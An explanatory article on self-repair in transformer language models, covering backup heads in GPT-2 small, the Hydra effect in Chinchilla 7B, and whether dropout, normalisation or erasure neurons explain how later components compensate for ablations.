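The adjustments are also gradual. When Gong and colleagues turned the name movers down in four equal steps, the magnitude of the backup heads' output rose almost linearly, by 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and finally 15.0%. Ahmad and colleagues measured similar responses.

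With the name movers ablated, Gong and colleagues held the eight backup heads at the outputs they had in the intact model. This lowered the logit difference by another 0.57, which shows that the backup heads' response offsets part of the ablation's effect. They also fixed the scaling factors of all the normalisation steps at their original values, and the backup heads still kept about 81% of their growth in score, so rescaling explains only a small part of that growth.

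### Does the case point to dropout?

Some of this is what we would expect if dropout had trained the model to cope with missing heads. The later backup heads can access the name independently of the name movers, and they compensate by contributing more when the name movers contribute less, rather than always sharing the work. Attention dropout can also imitate the loss of a name mover, because name movers put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the right name.

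Because the response is gradual, the dropout hypothesis can also explain why the model copes very well with losing all three name movers, even though attention dropout would very rarely have disabled them all at once. If the backup heads respond roughly in proportion to what is missing, whatever they learned from frequent single losses would also help when all three are removed.

The negative heads fit the hypothesis much less well. Copy suppression is useful on ordinary text even when every head is present. When McDougall and colleagues removed the direct effect of head 10.7, the model went from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. They say they do not know why such heads form, but they discuss three possibilities: the heads curb overconfidence, correct indiscriminate copying by earlier heads, or offset a side effect of using the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score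 output tokens. None of these involves dropout, and they also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout. A simple calculation suggests that dropout should, if anything, penalise heads that subtract other heads' outputs. So in the case that inspired the hypothesis, about two fifths of the later heads' compensation comes from copy suppression, which is useful even when no head is removed.

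Copy suppression also shows how one head can compensate for another without being a dedicated backup. Ablating head 10.7 leaves the repeated token with a higher score than usual, and head 11.10 then suppresses it more. Head 11.10 performs its usual computation on a stronger signal, but in an ablation experiment it looks like a backup for 10.7.

The backup name movers might also be useful when no head has been removed. Wang and colleagues found that how strongly a name mover writes a name depends closely on how much it attends to that name, which varies from sentence to sentence. The argument that a backup is worthless without dropout wrongly assumes that the earlier head always writes the name at full strength. A later head that adds more of the name when the earlier heads have written it weakly, and less when they have written it strongly, could reduce the prediction error in training without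 dropout. Nobody has shown that this is why GPT-2 small has such heads, but it would produce the same inhibition and gradual takeover.

The backup heads are active in the intact model, which fits this reading. Together they supply 0.57 of the 2.57 logit difference, and Gong and colleagues found that they attend to the right name about six times as strongly as other heads do. Wang and colleagues found that the backup heads vary, with some copying both names and others following the subject. This variety also looks more like a collection of heads with separate functions than a set of trained replacements.

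The circuit is also much better protected against the loss of some heads than others, which the hypothesis does not easily explain. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, removing the three name movers reduced the logit difference by 0.28. Removing the S-inhibition heads reduced it by 1.31, and removing the induction heads, which help to detect the repeated name, reduced it by 1.34. If dropout had made the model robust to faulty parts in general, one might expect it to compensate better for losing the S-inhibition and induction heads. The comparison is rough because both groups act through later heads, so their direct effect on the output is a poor guide to how much the logit difference would have fallen without any repair.

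These experiments all used finished models and didn't vary the training, and the case for the hypothesis rests mainly on one model. McDougall and colleagues also examined a GPT-2 small trained separately at Stanford. They found a head that suppressed the correct name less after the name movers were ablated, though its attention pattern differed from that of the negative heads in the original. This suggests at least some of the behaviour isn't an accident of one training run, but it doesn't isolate the effect of dropout.

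GPT-2 small was trained with dropout and shows self-repair, which is consistent with dropout being necessary for self-repair, merely strengthening it, or having nothing to do with it. Studying the model's heads in more detail is unlikely to settle the matter, because the same inhibitory connections could have formed in any of these cases. The most direct test would be to train a second GPT-2 small in exactly the same way but without dropout. Testing only whether dropout is necessary requires just a model trained without it, which McGrath and colleagues had.

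## Chinchilla 7B: self-repair in a model trained without dropout

McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind came across self-repair while trying to automate ablation studies. Their model followed the design and training recipe of Chinchilla, the company's 2022 language model, on a smaller scale. It has about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 32 layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads, together called an attention layer, followed by an MLP layer.

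The model was trained without dropout, stochastic depth or layer dropout. The last two methods skip whole layers at random. The team ablated whole layers, and a model trained with layers missing might simply have learned to work without them.

### The experiment

The prompts came from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements originally built to evaluate methods of editing a model's factual knowledge. McGrath and colleagues kept the subject and relation of each statement and left off the answer, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which should continue with "baseball". They used 1,209 of these prompts and, for each one, tracked the logit of the token that the intact model ranked highest.

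They then ablated the attention and MLP layers one at a time, changing each layer's output only at the last position of the prompt. They used resample ablation, replacing the output with the layer's output on another Counterfact prompt, and averaged the effects over 15 such prompts. On average, the ablated layer's own contribution to the logit fell to about zero. They preferred this method to zero ablation because a network that never trained with missing layers doesn't normally receive a vector of zeros as a layer's output.

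The ablation affected only the last position, so whatever the model had computed about Honus Wagner at earlier positions remained available. A backup would have to bypass the ablated layer, and later attention layers could do this by drawing on those earlier positions.

To see where any repair came from, the team recorded the direct effect of every later layer with and without the ablation. They called the total change the compensatory effect:

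compensatory effect = sum over all later layers of (direct effect after ablation − direct effect before ablation)

When they ablated an attention layer, this sum included the MLP layer directly after it. Suppose the ablated layer had been adding 1.0 to the logit of "baseball", and in response a later attention layer's contribution rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and a later MLP layer's from −0.5 to −0.2. The compensatory effect is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Apart from changes in the final normalisation, this is what Rushing and Nanda later called self-repair, broken down by layer.

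### Layer 18 and layer 20

In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while the other later attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues call this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. They admit that the name is not quite accurate, since sometimes only one layer responds and the model does not fully recover.

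Many later MLP layers responded differently. They lowered the answer's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation.

The final normalisation multiplies every layer's contribution by the same factor, so it can't explain this pattern. No single factor could enlarge layer 20's contribution, leave those of the other attention layers almost unchanged and shrink the negative contributions of the MLP layers. At least some of the later layers must have changed their outputs.

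McGrath and colleagues themselves called these examples largely anecdotal, so they went on to ablate every layer on every prompt.

### How much of the loss comes back

Ablating an early layer did a lot of damage even though early layers have almost no direct effect on the answer. Their output matters mainly because later layers use it. The last layers do have a direct effect, but few layers come after them to respond to an ablation.

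In between, the size of the response depended closely on how much the ablated layer had contributed. The relationship was strongest at attention layer 23, where a linear fit of the compensatory effect to the direct effect explained 92% of the variance across prompts.

The 92% figure measures how predictable the response was, not how much of the loss the model recovered. If later layers always restored exactly a tenth of the loss, the line would account for 100% of the variance, even though the model had recovered only 10%.

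The slope of the line is the amount recovered for each unit lost. The slope was below one at every layer past layer 13, so repair was incomplete on average. McGrath and colleagues estimate that in the middle layers, where the response was strongest, the later layers together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

### Toy equations for repair and erasure

McGrath and colleagues illustrate the two kinds of response with a simple model. An earlier part writes x, which normally equals some quantity u that depends on the prompt. A later part adds f(x, u), which makes the output

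y = x + f(x, u)

Ablation sets x to zero. They then ask which functions f would leave y unchanged, and give two:

- Erasure: f(x, u) = −x
- Self-repair: f(x, u) = 0 if x = u, and u otherwise

In the erasure equation, the later part cancels whatever the earlier part writes, so the output is always zero. In the self-repair equation, the later part adds nothing while the earlier part works normally and writes u when it doesn't, so the output is always u. This definition of self-repair is narrower than Rushing and Nanda's formula, which covers both cases.

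| Equation | Later part before ablation | Later part after ablation | Output before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −u | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 0 | u | u |

The later part's contribution rises by u in both cases, so the compensatory effect is the same. Distinguishing a backup from an eraser requires knowing what the later part contributed before the ablation.

A single later part can also both cancel some of an earlier part's contribution and partly replace it after ablation. Suppose f(x, u) = 0.4u − x. In the intact model, x equals u, so the later part contributes −0.6u, which cancels some of the earlier part's contribution. After ablation, x is 0, so the later part contributes 0.4u and partly replaces the earlier one. The total change is again u.

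Patrawala and colleagues found something similar in models whose neighbouring layers oppose each other. Working mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, they varied how much of one layer's output reached the next. The next layer's opposition changed almost linearly with that amount, strengthening when they doubled the output and weakening when they reduced it. When they removed the output entirely, the next layer wrote in the same direction as the missing output, most strongly in the earlier layers. They caution that such extreme changes put the model in states that do not occur in normal use, and that a separate mechanism may cause the reversal.

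The self-repair equation describes a switch, but the experiment could not show whether the later layers behave like one. The function f(x, u) = u − x matches the switch exactly when x is u or zero, and differs only in between. Ahmad and colleagues raise this objection to studies that only delete parts, since a deletion tests just one point on the curve. McGrath and colleagues describe the effects as approximately linear, but they compared different prompts and layers rather than gradually weakening one layer on one prompt. A switch would also produce a linear relationship in that comparison, because it always returns exactly as much as was lost.

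### From takeover to weaker erasure

The kind of repair depended on the depth of the ablated layer. When McGrath and colleagues ablated earlier layers, changes in later attention layers contributed much more. By layer 22, the response of the MLP layers predicted the total response considerably better, and at layer 23 almost the entire response came from MLP layers that erased less.

McGrath and colleagues do not explain the shift. It isn't due to a lack of later attention layers that could respond, since several come after layer 23. Perhaps the model has usually finished retrieving the fact by then, and later attention layers are no longer involved in retrieving it.

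McGrath and colleagues at one point attribute the 92% figure to the Hydra effect, but at layer 23 hardly any of the response came from one attention layer taking over from another. Their clearest numerical result is therefore about weaker erasure. The evidence for takeover comes from ablations at shallower layers, where the overall relationship was looser, and from individual examples such as layers 18 and 20.

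The purpose of the erasure is also unclear. The late MLP layers tend to lower the probability of the model's top prediction, and McGrath and colleagues ask whether this might recalibrate its predictions across a wider range of tokens. Researchers have suggested a similar role for the heads in GPT-2 small that suppress names. If erasure does recalibrate predictions, it is useful in ordinary operation, and the repair after an ablation is a side effect.

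### Does the result disprove the dropout hypothesis?

McGrath and colleagues say that they "disprove" Wang and colleagues' dropout hypothesis, because their own model repaired itself after training without dropout.

These results do disprove the claim that self-repair always requires dropout, whether or not layer 20 acts as a backup. The weaker erasure at layer 23 also counts as self-repair under the usual formula, and it is a change in what later layers write, so normalisation can't account for it.

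One could still claim, more narrowly, that erasure arises with or without dropout but true backups require it. The evidence against this claim is weaker because McGrath and colleagues measured whole attention layers, not individual heads. A layer's contribution can rise because one of its heads supplies more of the answer or because another suppresses the answer less, as the negative heads in GPT-2 small do after the name movers are removed.

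The same kind of suppression is less likely here, because those heads act on words that have already appeared in the text, and "baseball" does not appear in the prompt about Honus Wagner. Layer 20 therefore probably contains a backup, but the experiment doesn't establish this, because some other kind of suppression could be involved.

Whether dropout contributed to self-repair in GPT-2 small is a separate matter. The two experiments differ in almost every respect.

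| | GPT-2 small | Chinchilla 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout in training | Yes | No |
| Number of layers | 12 | 32 |
| Task | Copy the right name from the sentence | Recall a fact |
| What researchers ablated | Three attention heads together | One whole layer at a time |
| Replacement | Average output on similar sentences, or zeros | Output on 15 other prompts |
| What they measured | Right name's logit minus wrong name's | Logit of the model's top choice |
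| Share of the loss restored | About 89% with zeros | About 70% in middle layers |

GPT-2 small recovered more of what it lost, as expected if dropout increases self-repair, but any of the other differences could also be responsible. For example, removing a whole layer may disrupt more of the computation that later layers depend on than removing three heads does. The task also matters, because a later head can easily copy a name that is still in the sentence, but a later layer can restore a fact only if it has another way to retrieve it.

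Self-repair can also have different causes in different models. Dropout could have led GPT-2 to develop backup heads even though something else produced self-repair in Chinchilla 7B. The Chinchilla result doesn't show whether dropout is sufficient for self-repair, either.

Chinchilla 7B does weaken the case for dropout, though. Dropout offered a plausible explanation for the surprising ability to self-repair. Since ordinary training produced a similar ability in Chinchilla 7B without dropout, the same process could have produced self-repair in GPT-2.

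### Natural dropout

McGrath and colleagues replace the hypothesis they rejected with the suggestion that the Hydra effect may be useless when the model is in use but helpful during training. If training occasionally breaks components by accident, the model goes through a kind of "natural dropout" and benefits from being able to work without them. They stress that this is a conjecture. They also mention superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, as a suggested alternative, but do not develop it.

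They don't say how training would break a component, but one possibility is that a weight update that reduces the error on one batch of text could spoil what a head does on other text. Until later updates fixed the head, a later component that made up for the fault would reduce the error, so training would strengthen that component.

This resembles dropout, but the pressure to develop a backup could be much weaker. In the earlier two-unit example, a backup reduces the expected error by 0.09 at a drop rate of 0.1. If accidental damage disabled the first unit on only one example in a thousand, the reduction would be about 0.001, ninety times smaller. Nobody knows the true rate, which alone could determine whether the conjecture is right.

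Accidental damage also lasts longer than dropout, which removes a unit for only one example at a time. A head that training has damaged stays damaged until training corrects it. The model can reduce its error by repairing that head, in which case it never needs a backup. If a backup does form, but the head then recovers and doesn't fail again, the backup brings no further benefit and later updates may dismantle it.

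Another problem is that natural dropout would explain only part of the Chinchilla result. It could explain why attention layers take over from one another, but not the erasure behind nearly all of the response at layer 23, because frequent breakdowns should discourage erasure, just as ordinary dropout should.

Patrawala and colleagues provide some evidence on this point from checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OLMo 7B, an openly documented language model. They found no consistent opposition between neighbouring layers 5% of the way through training, but it had begun to appear by 21% and then strengthened and spread to more layers. If breakdowns were common enough to shape the model, one might expect them to hold this opposition back. The comparison is loose, since opposition between neighbouring layers isn't quite the same as late MLP layers erasing the answer.

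### How to test it

If the natural dropout hypothesis is right, heads and layers should lose their function fairly often during training, and self-repair should increase after these failures. The components that failed most often should also have the best backups by the end of training.

Researchers could look for this by measuring each head's function and self-repair at many checkpoints. If a head's backup is in place before the head first fails, that head's failures did not create the backup.

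Loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training error, could also be used to test the natural dropout explanation, because many components may malfunction at once during a spike. One could return to a checkpoint from just before a spike, continue training without the batches that set it off, and compare the resulting model with the original, which went through the spike. If natural dropout causes self-repair, the original should show more of it.

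The learning rate sets how large each adjustment to the weights is. Larger adjustments probably break more components, so models trained at higher rates should be better at self-repair too. But the learning rate also affects how well a model learns and which solution it finds, so a difference in self-repair would not by itself confirm the conjecture.

In the cleanest experiment, researchers would occasionally damage randomly chosen heads during training by scrambling their weights, and would vary only how often they did so. If self-repair didn't increase even with frequent damage, the natural dropout explanation would be hard to defend. An increase would show that damage can produce backups, but not whether ordinary training does enough damage to produce them.

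### The evidence by 2026

No published study appears to have run any of these tests as of October 2026. Some evidence supports the premise that heads lose their function during training.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed the Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. Early in training, the models learned tasks such as choosing "Mary" over "John", and they generally stayed good at them. Heads that had performed a particular function sometimes later performed it weakly or not at all, and other heads took over, but the overall method of solving the task stayed much the same.

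*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) finds similar turnover in induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by finding its earlier occurrence. In Pythia 1B and OLMoE, a related open model, the first and final sets of induction heads shared about a third of their combined members. The overlap was just as low in OLMo 1B, but the original heads kept their role and new ones joined them.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) covers the heads that make a verb agree with its subject. In Pythia 1B, two heads in layer 15 did nearly all of this work at first. By step 18,000 of 143,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and it remained so for the rest of training.

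So heads do stop doing particular tasks during training, but not necessarily because something failed. Training may have gradually shifted the task to a better head, without the model ever having to compensate for a failure. The agreement heads also show why replacement during training isn't the same as self-repair. When a researcher ablates a head in layer 15, a head in layer 13 can't compensate, because it has already run.

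The available checkpoints are too far apart to settle this. After the first 1,000 steps, the Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, and each model processes about 2.1 billion tokens between one checkpoint and the next. A head could fail, recover and fail again between two checkpoints without either one showing it.

*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) tracks self-repair during extra training on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Self-repair of head 9.9, one of GPT-2 small's name movers, grew steadily until it changed abruptly. The paper suggests that dropout and a general strengthening of the circuit added more backup heads, but does not test this. The increase might not reflect new backups. Self-repair is measured in logits, so it also grows if head 9.9 writes the name more strongly and the rest of the model restores the same share as before.

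The most developed alternative to natural dropout comes from Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*. They trace the Hydra effect to the structure of text. Different parts of a document often give separate clues to the same underlying fact, such as the document's topic, and they argue that training develops separate parts of the network to use each clue. If the clues overlap, a second one adds little once the network has used the first. If the part that uses the first clue is then removed, the second clue has more effect. This would produce compensation even if no part of the network had failed during training.

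To test the idea, they trained small transformers on artificial sequences made up of several segments. In one version, a hidden variable influenced the whole sequence, so each segment gave clues about the others, while the other version had similar surface statistics but no shared variable. Compensation between heads emerged clearly in the first version and stayed near zero in the second, and the difference at the end of training was 1.82 standard deviations. When they ablated whole layers, as McGrath and colleagues had done, the difference was weaker and was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests they ran.

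They then compared larger models. One trained on text in which each token depended only on a few preceding tokens showed no Hydra effect, but one trained on text from an artificial grammar with nested structure showed a stronger effect than OLMo-1B, which was trained on real text.

These results count against the idea that accidental damage alone is enough to produce compensation. Rohweder and colleagues used the same training procedure for both kinds of data, so components presumably broke in both cases, but compensation appeared in only one. The results don't rule out that damage contributes. Without a shared variable, a backup may have had no second source of information to use, however often the first component failed.

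Their theory also doesn't fit Chinchilla 7B exactly. It implies that an ablation should not lower the correct token's score on average, but McGrath and colleagues found that about 30% of the drop remained even where repair was strongest. The theorists' measure, like the compensatory effect, rises both when a later part takes over and when a later part erases less, so it can't show which of the two the structure of the data produces.

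The timing of the effect is also ambiguous. Both OLMo-1B and the grammar model showed compensation in their deeper layers very early in training, and it later became concentrated in the middle layers. This early start suggests that self-repair can develop without a long history of failures. But a model's weights also change quickly at that stage, so training may break components most often then.

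## Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama measured with one method

GPT-2 small and Chinchilla 7B both show self-repair, but the experiments on them differed in the kind of part removed, what replaced it, and the task. Rushing and Nanda avoided these differences by measuring seven models with one method. OpenAI trained three of the models, GPT-2 small, medium and large, with dropout. EleutherAI trained another three, the Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, without it. The seventh is Meta's Llama-7B, whose published training recipe mentions no dropout.

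### The measurement

Rushing and Nanda used ordinary text from the Pile, the dataset on which EleutherAI trained Pythia, rather than a narrow task. They ran 1 million tokens through GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and the Pythia models, and fewer through GPT-2 large and Llama-7B. They resample-ablated the heads one at a time and calculated self-repair for the token that actually came next.

Most heads contribute noticeably on only a few tokens, so an average over all the text would mostly cover tokens where the head contributed little. Rushing and Nanda therefore kept only the 2% of tokens on which each head's direct effect was largest (20,000 out of 1 million). This selection also increases the share of repair that comes from normalisation, because when one head strongly promotes the correct token, other parts of the model usually do too.

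### Repair in all three families

Rushing and Nanda plot each head's average self-repair against its depth in the model, with a line through each model's layer averages. The values tend to be negative in early layers, because later parts of the model work worse without the ablated head. In many later layers they are positive, which means the model repairs some of the loss. Rushing and Nanda describe this repair as robust across model sizes and families.

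Pythia was trained without dropout and still repairs the loss of single heads, so dropout isn't necessary for repair at that level. The Chinchilla experiment had shown this only for whole attention layers, where the response might have come from the size of the disturbance.

It is harder to tell from the plot whether dropout *increases* repair. If dropout were the main source of repair, the three GPT-2 lines should lie well above the others in the later layers. Rushing and Nanda report no such gap, but they weren't looking for one, since their paper never mentions dropout. They also show the layer averages only as lines on a plot, without numbers to compare.

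Even exact figures wouldn't show whether dropout increases self-repair, because the plot measures repair in logits, not as a share of the lost effect. A head with a direct effect of 1.0 appears at 0.5 if the model recovers half of it, while a head with a direct effect of 0.4 appears at only 0.4 even if the model recovers all of it. A model whose heads have larger direct effects can therefore have a higher line while recovering a smaller share of them. The model families also differ in many ways besides dropout.

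### Partial and erratic

Ablating a repaired head still lowers the correct token's logit on average. In the Chinchilla experiment, later layers made up for about 70% of the drop where repair was strongest, but Rushing and Nanda found no comparable rule for heads. They write that the data clearly contradict a hypothesis such as 70% repair for all late heads, because heads in the same layer differ so much.

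Self-repair also varies from token to token for the same head. For four heads in Pythia-410M, Rushing and Nanda plotted direct effect against the change in the logit after ablation on 5,000 individual tokens. Two of the heads are clearly repaired on average, but on single tokens the repair ranges from almost nothing to more than the head had contributed, in which case the model predicts the correct token better without the head. For the other two, the size of the direct effect is a poor predictor of the change in the logit. One of these two has large direct effects on some tokens, so later computation may be restoring nearly all of those effects.

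Smaller ablations did not give cleaner results, although Rushing and Nanda had suspected they would. They had suspected that similar irregularity in the Chinchilla results came from removing whole layers.

This irregularity is not strong evidence against dropout. A head can do several jobs, and training may have provided a backup for only some of them, so the backup would not necessarily respond whenever the head is missing. The four heads also come from a model trained without dropout. The same plot for GPT-2 medium would be a useful comparison. If dropout trained that model's backups, repair there should follow the size of the loss more closely than in Pythia.

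Rushing and Nanda also observed that previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to be repaired, which bears more directly on dropout. A previous-token head puts most of its attention on one token, so attention dropout often removes nearly all of its output. If attention dropout teaches a model to replace heads, such heads should be among the best protected. But the observation is anecdotal, and Rushing and Nanda don't say which models they made it in. Their method is also poorly suited to previous-token and induction heads, because it measures the repair of direct effects and these heads matter mainly for what they pass to later heads.

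### Repair by normalisation

Some of the repaired heads in Pythia-1B are in the last layer. Pythia runs each layer's attention heads and MLP in parallel, so no head or neuron comes after these heads to respond when they are removed. Part of their contribution is still restored, and the only remaining step that could do this is the final normalisation.

This step divides the residual stream by a number S, which is proportional to the length of the stream. Before the ablation, the correct token's logit is

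logit = (w·r)/S

where r is the residual stream and w the direction that raises this token's score. Constants are left out. Ablating a head in the last layer changes r by some amount ΔH, the new output minus the old one, and the length changes too, from S to S′. The new logit is

new logit = (w·r + w·ΔH)/S′

By convention, direct effects use the original scale, so the change in the head's direct effect is (w·ΔH)/S. Writing both terms of the new logit with S instead of S′ brings in the ratio S/S′, and subtracting the old logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

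change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect)

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02 because the stream is about 2% shorter. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30, and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.21, and the usual formula gives self-repair of −0.21 − (−0.5) = 0.29, more than half of the loss, even though no later head or neuron changed its output.

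The gain depends mostly on how high the logit already was, and very little on what the head contributed. If a head with a direct effect of only 0.2 produced the same ratio, removing it would raise the logit by about 0.10. Normalisation alone can therefore produce some cases where a model does better without a head.

Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream because the outputs of a model's parts tend to point in similar directions. If the stream has a length of 100 and a head supplies 2 of that in the same direction, removing the head leaves 98. A replacement taken from unrelated text is unlikely to point the same way, so it doesn't restore the length. The alignment is strongest where the head most promotes the correct token, and those are the tokens Rushing and Nanda selected.

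They tested this on one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, using the top 2% of its tokens.

| Replacement for the head's output | Tokens on which the scale factor fell |
|---|---|
| Output on unrelated text | 90.66% |
| Average output | 98.75% |
| Zeros | 100% |

For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting it. But for one of two last-layer heads that Rushing and Nanda examined in GPT-2 small, zero ablation changed the scale by about as much as the other two replacements did.

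Rescaling can't explain much of the repair in the sentence about Mary and John. It multiplies both names' logits by the same factor, so it adds little to the difference between them when that difference is small. Zero ablation of the name movers left a logit difference of 2.29, with 2.24 of the loss repaired. Even if the ablation had shortened the residual stream by 10%, rescaling would have supplied only about 0.23 of that repair. Rescaling can affect the measurement on ordinary text much more, because that measurement uses the correct token's whole logit.

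### How much of the loss normalisation restores

Rushing and Nanda added up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers, and attributed the rest of the self-repair to the final normalisation. They estimated that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers and models.

Rushing and Nanda describe the figure as only a rough indication. When a head's direct effect is close to zero, dividing by it gives enormous percentages, and a few of these can dominate the average. They therefore kept only the top 2% of tokens and limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100.

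The cap changes the average. If normalisation restores 60% of the direct effect on one token and makes the loss worse by 50% on another, the plain average is 5%, but the cap turns the −50% into zero and raises the average to 30%. The cap also lowers values above 100%, which are common. Rushing and Nanda point out that an average of 30% could even mean that normalisation restores more than the whole direct effect in 30% of cases and little in the others.

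The 30% is calculated as a share of the head's direct effect, although elsewhere the paper describes it as if it were a share of the self-repair. If a model restores 50% of a head's direct effect, and normalisation restores 30% of the direct effect, then normalisation accounts for 60% of the self-repair.

### Erasure neurons

In Chinchilla 7B, much of the repair came from late MLP layers that pushed the answer down less after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda traced a good part of the effect in such layers to small sets of neurons.

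They ablated a head in Pythia-160M that feeds into the last MLP layer and picked the tokens on which that layer repaired the most. On each of these tokens, they found the neuron that had contributed most to the repair. It had usually been lowering the correct token's logit in the intact model, and after the ablation it lowered it less. The layer as a whole, however, nearly always raised the correct token's logit. Someone who measured only the layer's total would see it raise that logit more after the ablation and could miss that the main change was a neuron lowering it less. This is a reason to be cautious about claims that one layer takes over another's role when researchers have measured only whole layers.

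Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head in each of four models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M and Llama-7B) and ranked the neurons of the last MLP layer by how much they repaired. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in that layer restored at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases.

Roughly 60% of the layer's neurons hardly change. The other 40% make small adjustments in both directions that largely cancel, so the neurons at the top of the ranking can add up to more than the layer's total repair. The top neurons also vary with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda suggest a connection with known neurons that each lower the scores of some group of related words, which would explain why the top neurons differ between texts.

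In GPT-2 small and the two Pythia models, the neurons that repaired most were typically erasers. In Llama-7B, on average only the top neuron was. Erasure neurons therefore occur with and without dropout. This is only weak evidence against the simple arithmetic suggesting that dropout should discourage parts that subtract what others add. GPT-2's dropout masks the combined output of an MLP layer and never removes individual neurons, and measuring one head per model can't show whether GPT-2 has less erasure than it would have had without dropout.

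### How far an ablation pushes

Erasure neurons fit the account by Ahmad and colleagues, in which later parts of the model already counteract earlier ones before any ablation. In this account, the amount of apparent repair after an ablation depends on how far the replacement value is from the original, which they express as a dose.

Their four models were versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral trained to follow instructions, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used between 478 and 598 pairs of true-or-false statements for each model. The two statements in a pair differ only in the fact asserted, which is right in one and wrong in the other. For one of the main neurons behind the model's verdict, let a be its activation on the statement shown and a′ its activation on the partner. If an experimenter sets the neuron to the value v, the dose is

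λ = 2(m − v)/Δ, where m = (a + a′)/2 and Δ = a′ − a

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it halfway between its values on the true and false statements, and a dose of −1 sets it to its value on the opposite statement. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on the paired false statement, so m is 4 and Δ is −4.

| Setting for the neuron on the true statement | Value | Dose |
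|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 6 | +1 |
| Average over the two statements | 4 | 0 |
| Value from the false partner | 2 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 |

In this example, zeroing the neuron pushes it past the value that the false statement produces, so later parts of the model receive a stronger signal for "false" than that statement would have given.

The usual ablation methods do not control the dose. Mean ablation is neutral on average if the reference set contains equal numbers of true and false statements, but when the neuron barely distinguishes the two statements in a pair, Δ is small and the dose becomes large. Ahmad and colleagues found values as far as 5.1 from neutral. When the original statement is true, resample ablation from a balanced set is about equally likely to draw another true statement, which changes almost nothing, or a false one, which reverses the signal.

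Their strongest example is a neuron in the last layers of Qwen. On true statements in the intact model, it reduces the gap between the scores for "true" and "false" by 2.86. At a dose of −1, it reduces the gap by only 0.50. An ablation study would record this change as a gain of 2.36, even though the neuron still pushes the model away from the right answer. At a dose of −3, well outside the range of natural activations, the neuron increases the gap by 2.93. A study that compared only the intact model with the −3 setting would find that the neuron switches from reducing the gap to increasing it, and might well call it a backup.

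Ahmad and colleagues fitted a straight line to each later unit's response at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the response at +½ and −½. The lines accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation at the new doses, depending on the model. The weights alone also partly predicted how strongly a unit would respond. Responses tended to be stronger when the direction that the main neuron writes more closely matched the directions that the later unit reads, with a rank correlation between 0.55 and 0.82. The weights did not predict whether a unit would oppose or reinforce the signal.

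If this account carries over to ordinary text, some of the irregularity that Rushing and Nanda found arose because their replacements each came from a different piece of text and so disturbed the head by different amounts. Ahmad and colleagues derive this from their equation, but they did not repeat the measurement on ordinary text.

The equation has limits even on their own task. A curve through the measured points predicted the new doses better than the straight line did, so the tests show a gradual response but not an exactly proportional one. Beyond a dose of −1, most responses level off. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that their results don't rule out a true backup elsewhere, a unit that hardly responds to the signal in the intact model and becomes active only when an ablation removes that signal.

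In Ahmad and colleagues' experiment, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change for the three neurons they checked. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda, because giving a neuron the opposite signal doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream the way deleting it does. Ahmad and colleagues say their result doesn't apply to deletion.

Their test on GPT-2 small is more relevant to the dropout question. They gradually replaced the output of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 with output that favoured the other name. The negative head 10.7 responded about seven times as strongly as any other head, while backup heads 10.1 and 10.6 did not measurably respond. Yet when researchers replaced the name movers' output with zeros, head 10.6's contribution to the logit difference tripled.

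Training with dropout might produce this behavior, because dropout removes outputs and never replaces them with wrong ones. A backup head trained this way could respond to a missing name but not to a wrong one. However, the two experiments measured the heads' contributions differently, and in a second version of Ahmad and colleagues' test, which used a different reference value, all ten of the later heads responded. An experiment that set the name movers to zero and to the wrong name, with the same measure for both, would show whether the difference is real.

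### What is left for dropout to explain

Normalisation repairs a loss in any model that rescales its residual stream before the output, however the model was trained, so dropout isn't needed to explain this part of self-repair. Erasure has to be learned, but it is active even when no part is missing, and Pythia learned it without dropout. Dropout may still affect how much erasure a model has. As an explanation of why a model can replace missing parts, dropout applies only to the remaining self-repair, in which later parts supply more of the answer than they did before the loss.

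Comparing total repair across models can hide differences in the part that normalisation does not supply. For example, two models could each restore 0.5 of a logit, with 0.3 coming from normalisation. The other 0.2 could come from weaker erasure in the first model and from backup heads in the second. If dropout encourages backups and discourages erasure, it could turn the first model into the second without moving its line on Rushing and Nanda's plot.

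To detect such a shift, one would hold the final normalisation at its original scale, then count the later parts that had opposed the answer before the ablation separately from those that had not. For ablation studies in general, Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing the normalisation, avoiding zero ablation, or passing the altered output only to chosen later parts. But their comparison of the three families doesn't separate backups from erasers.

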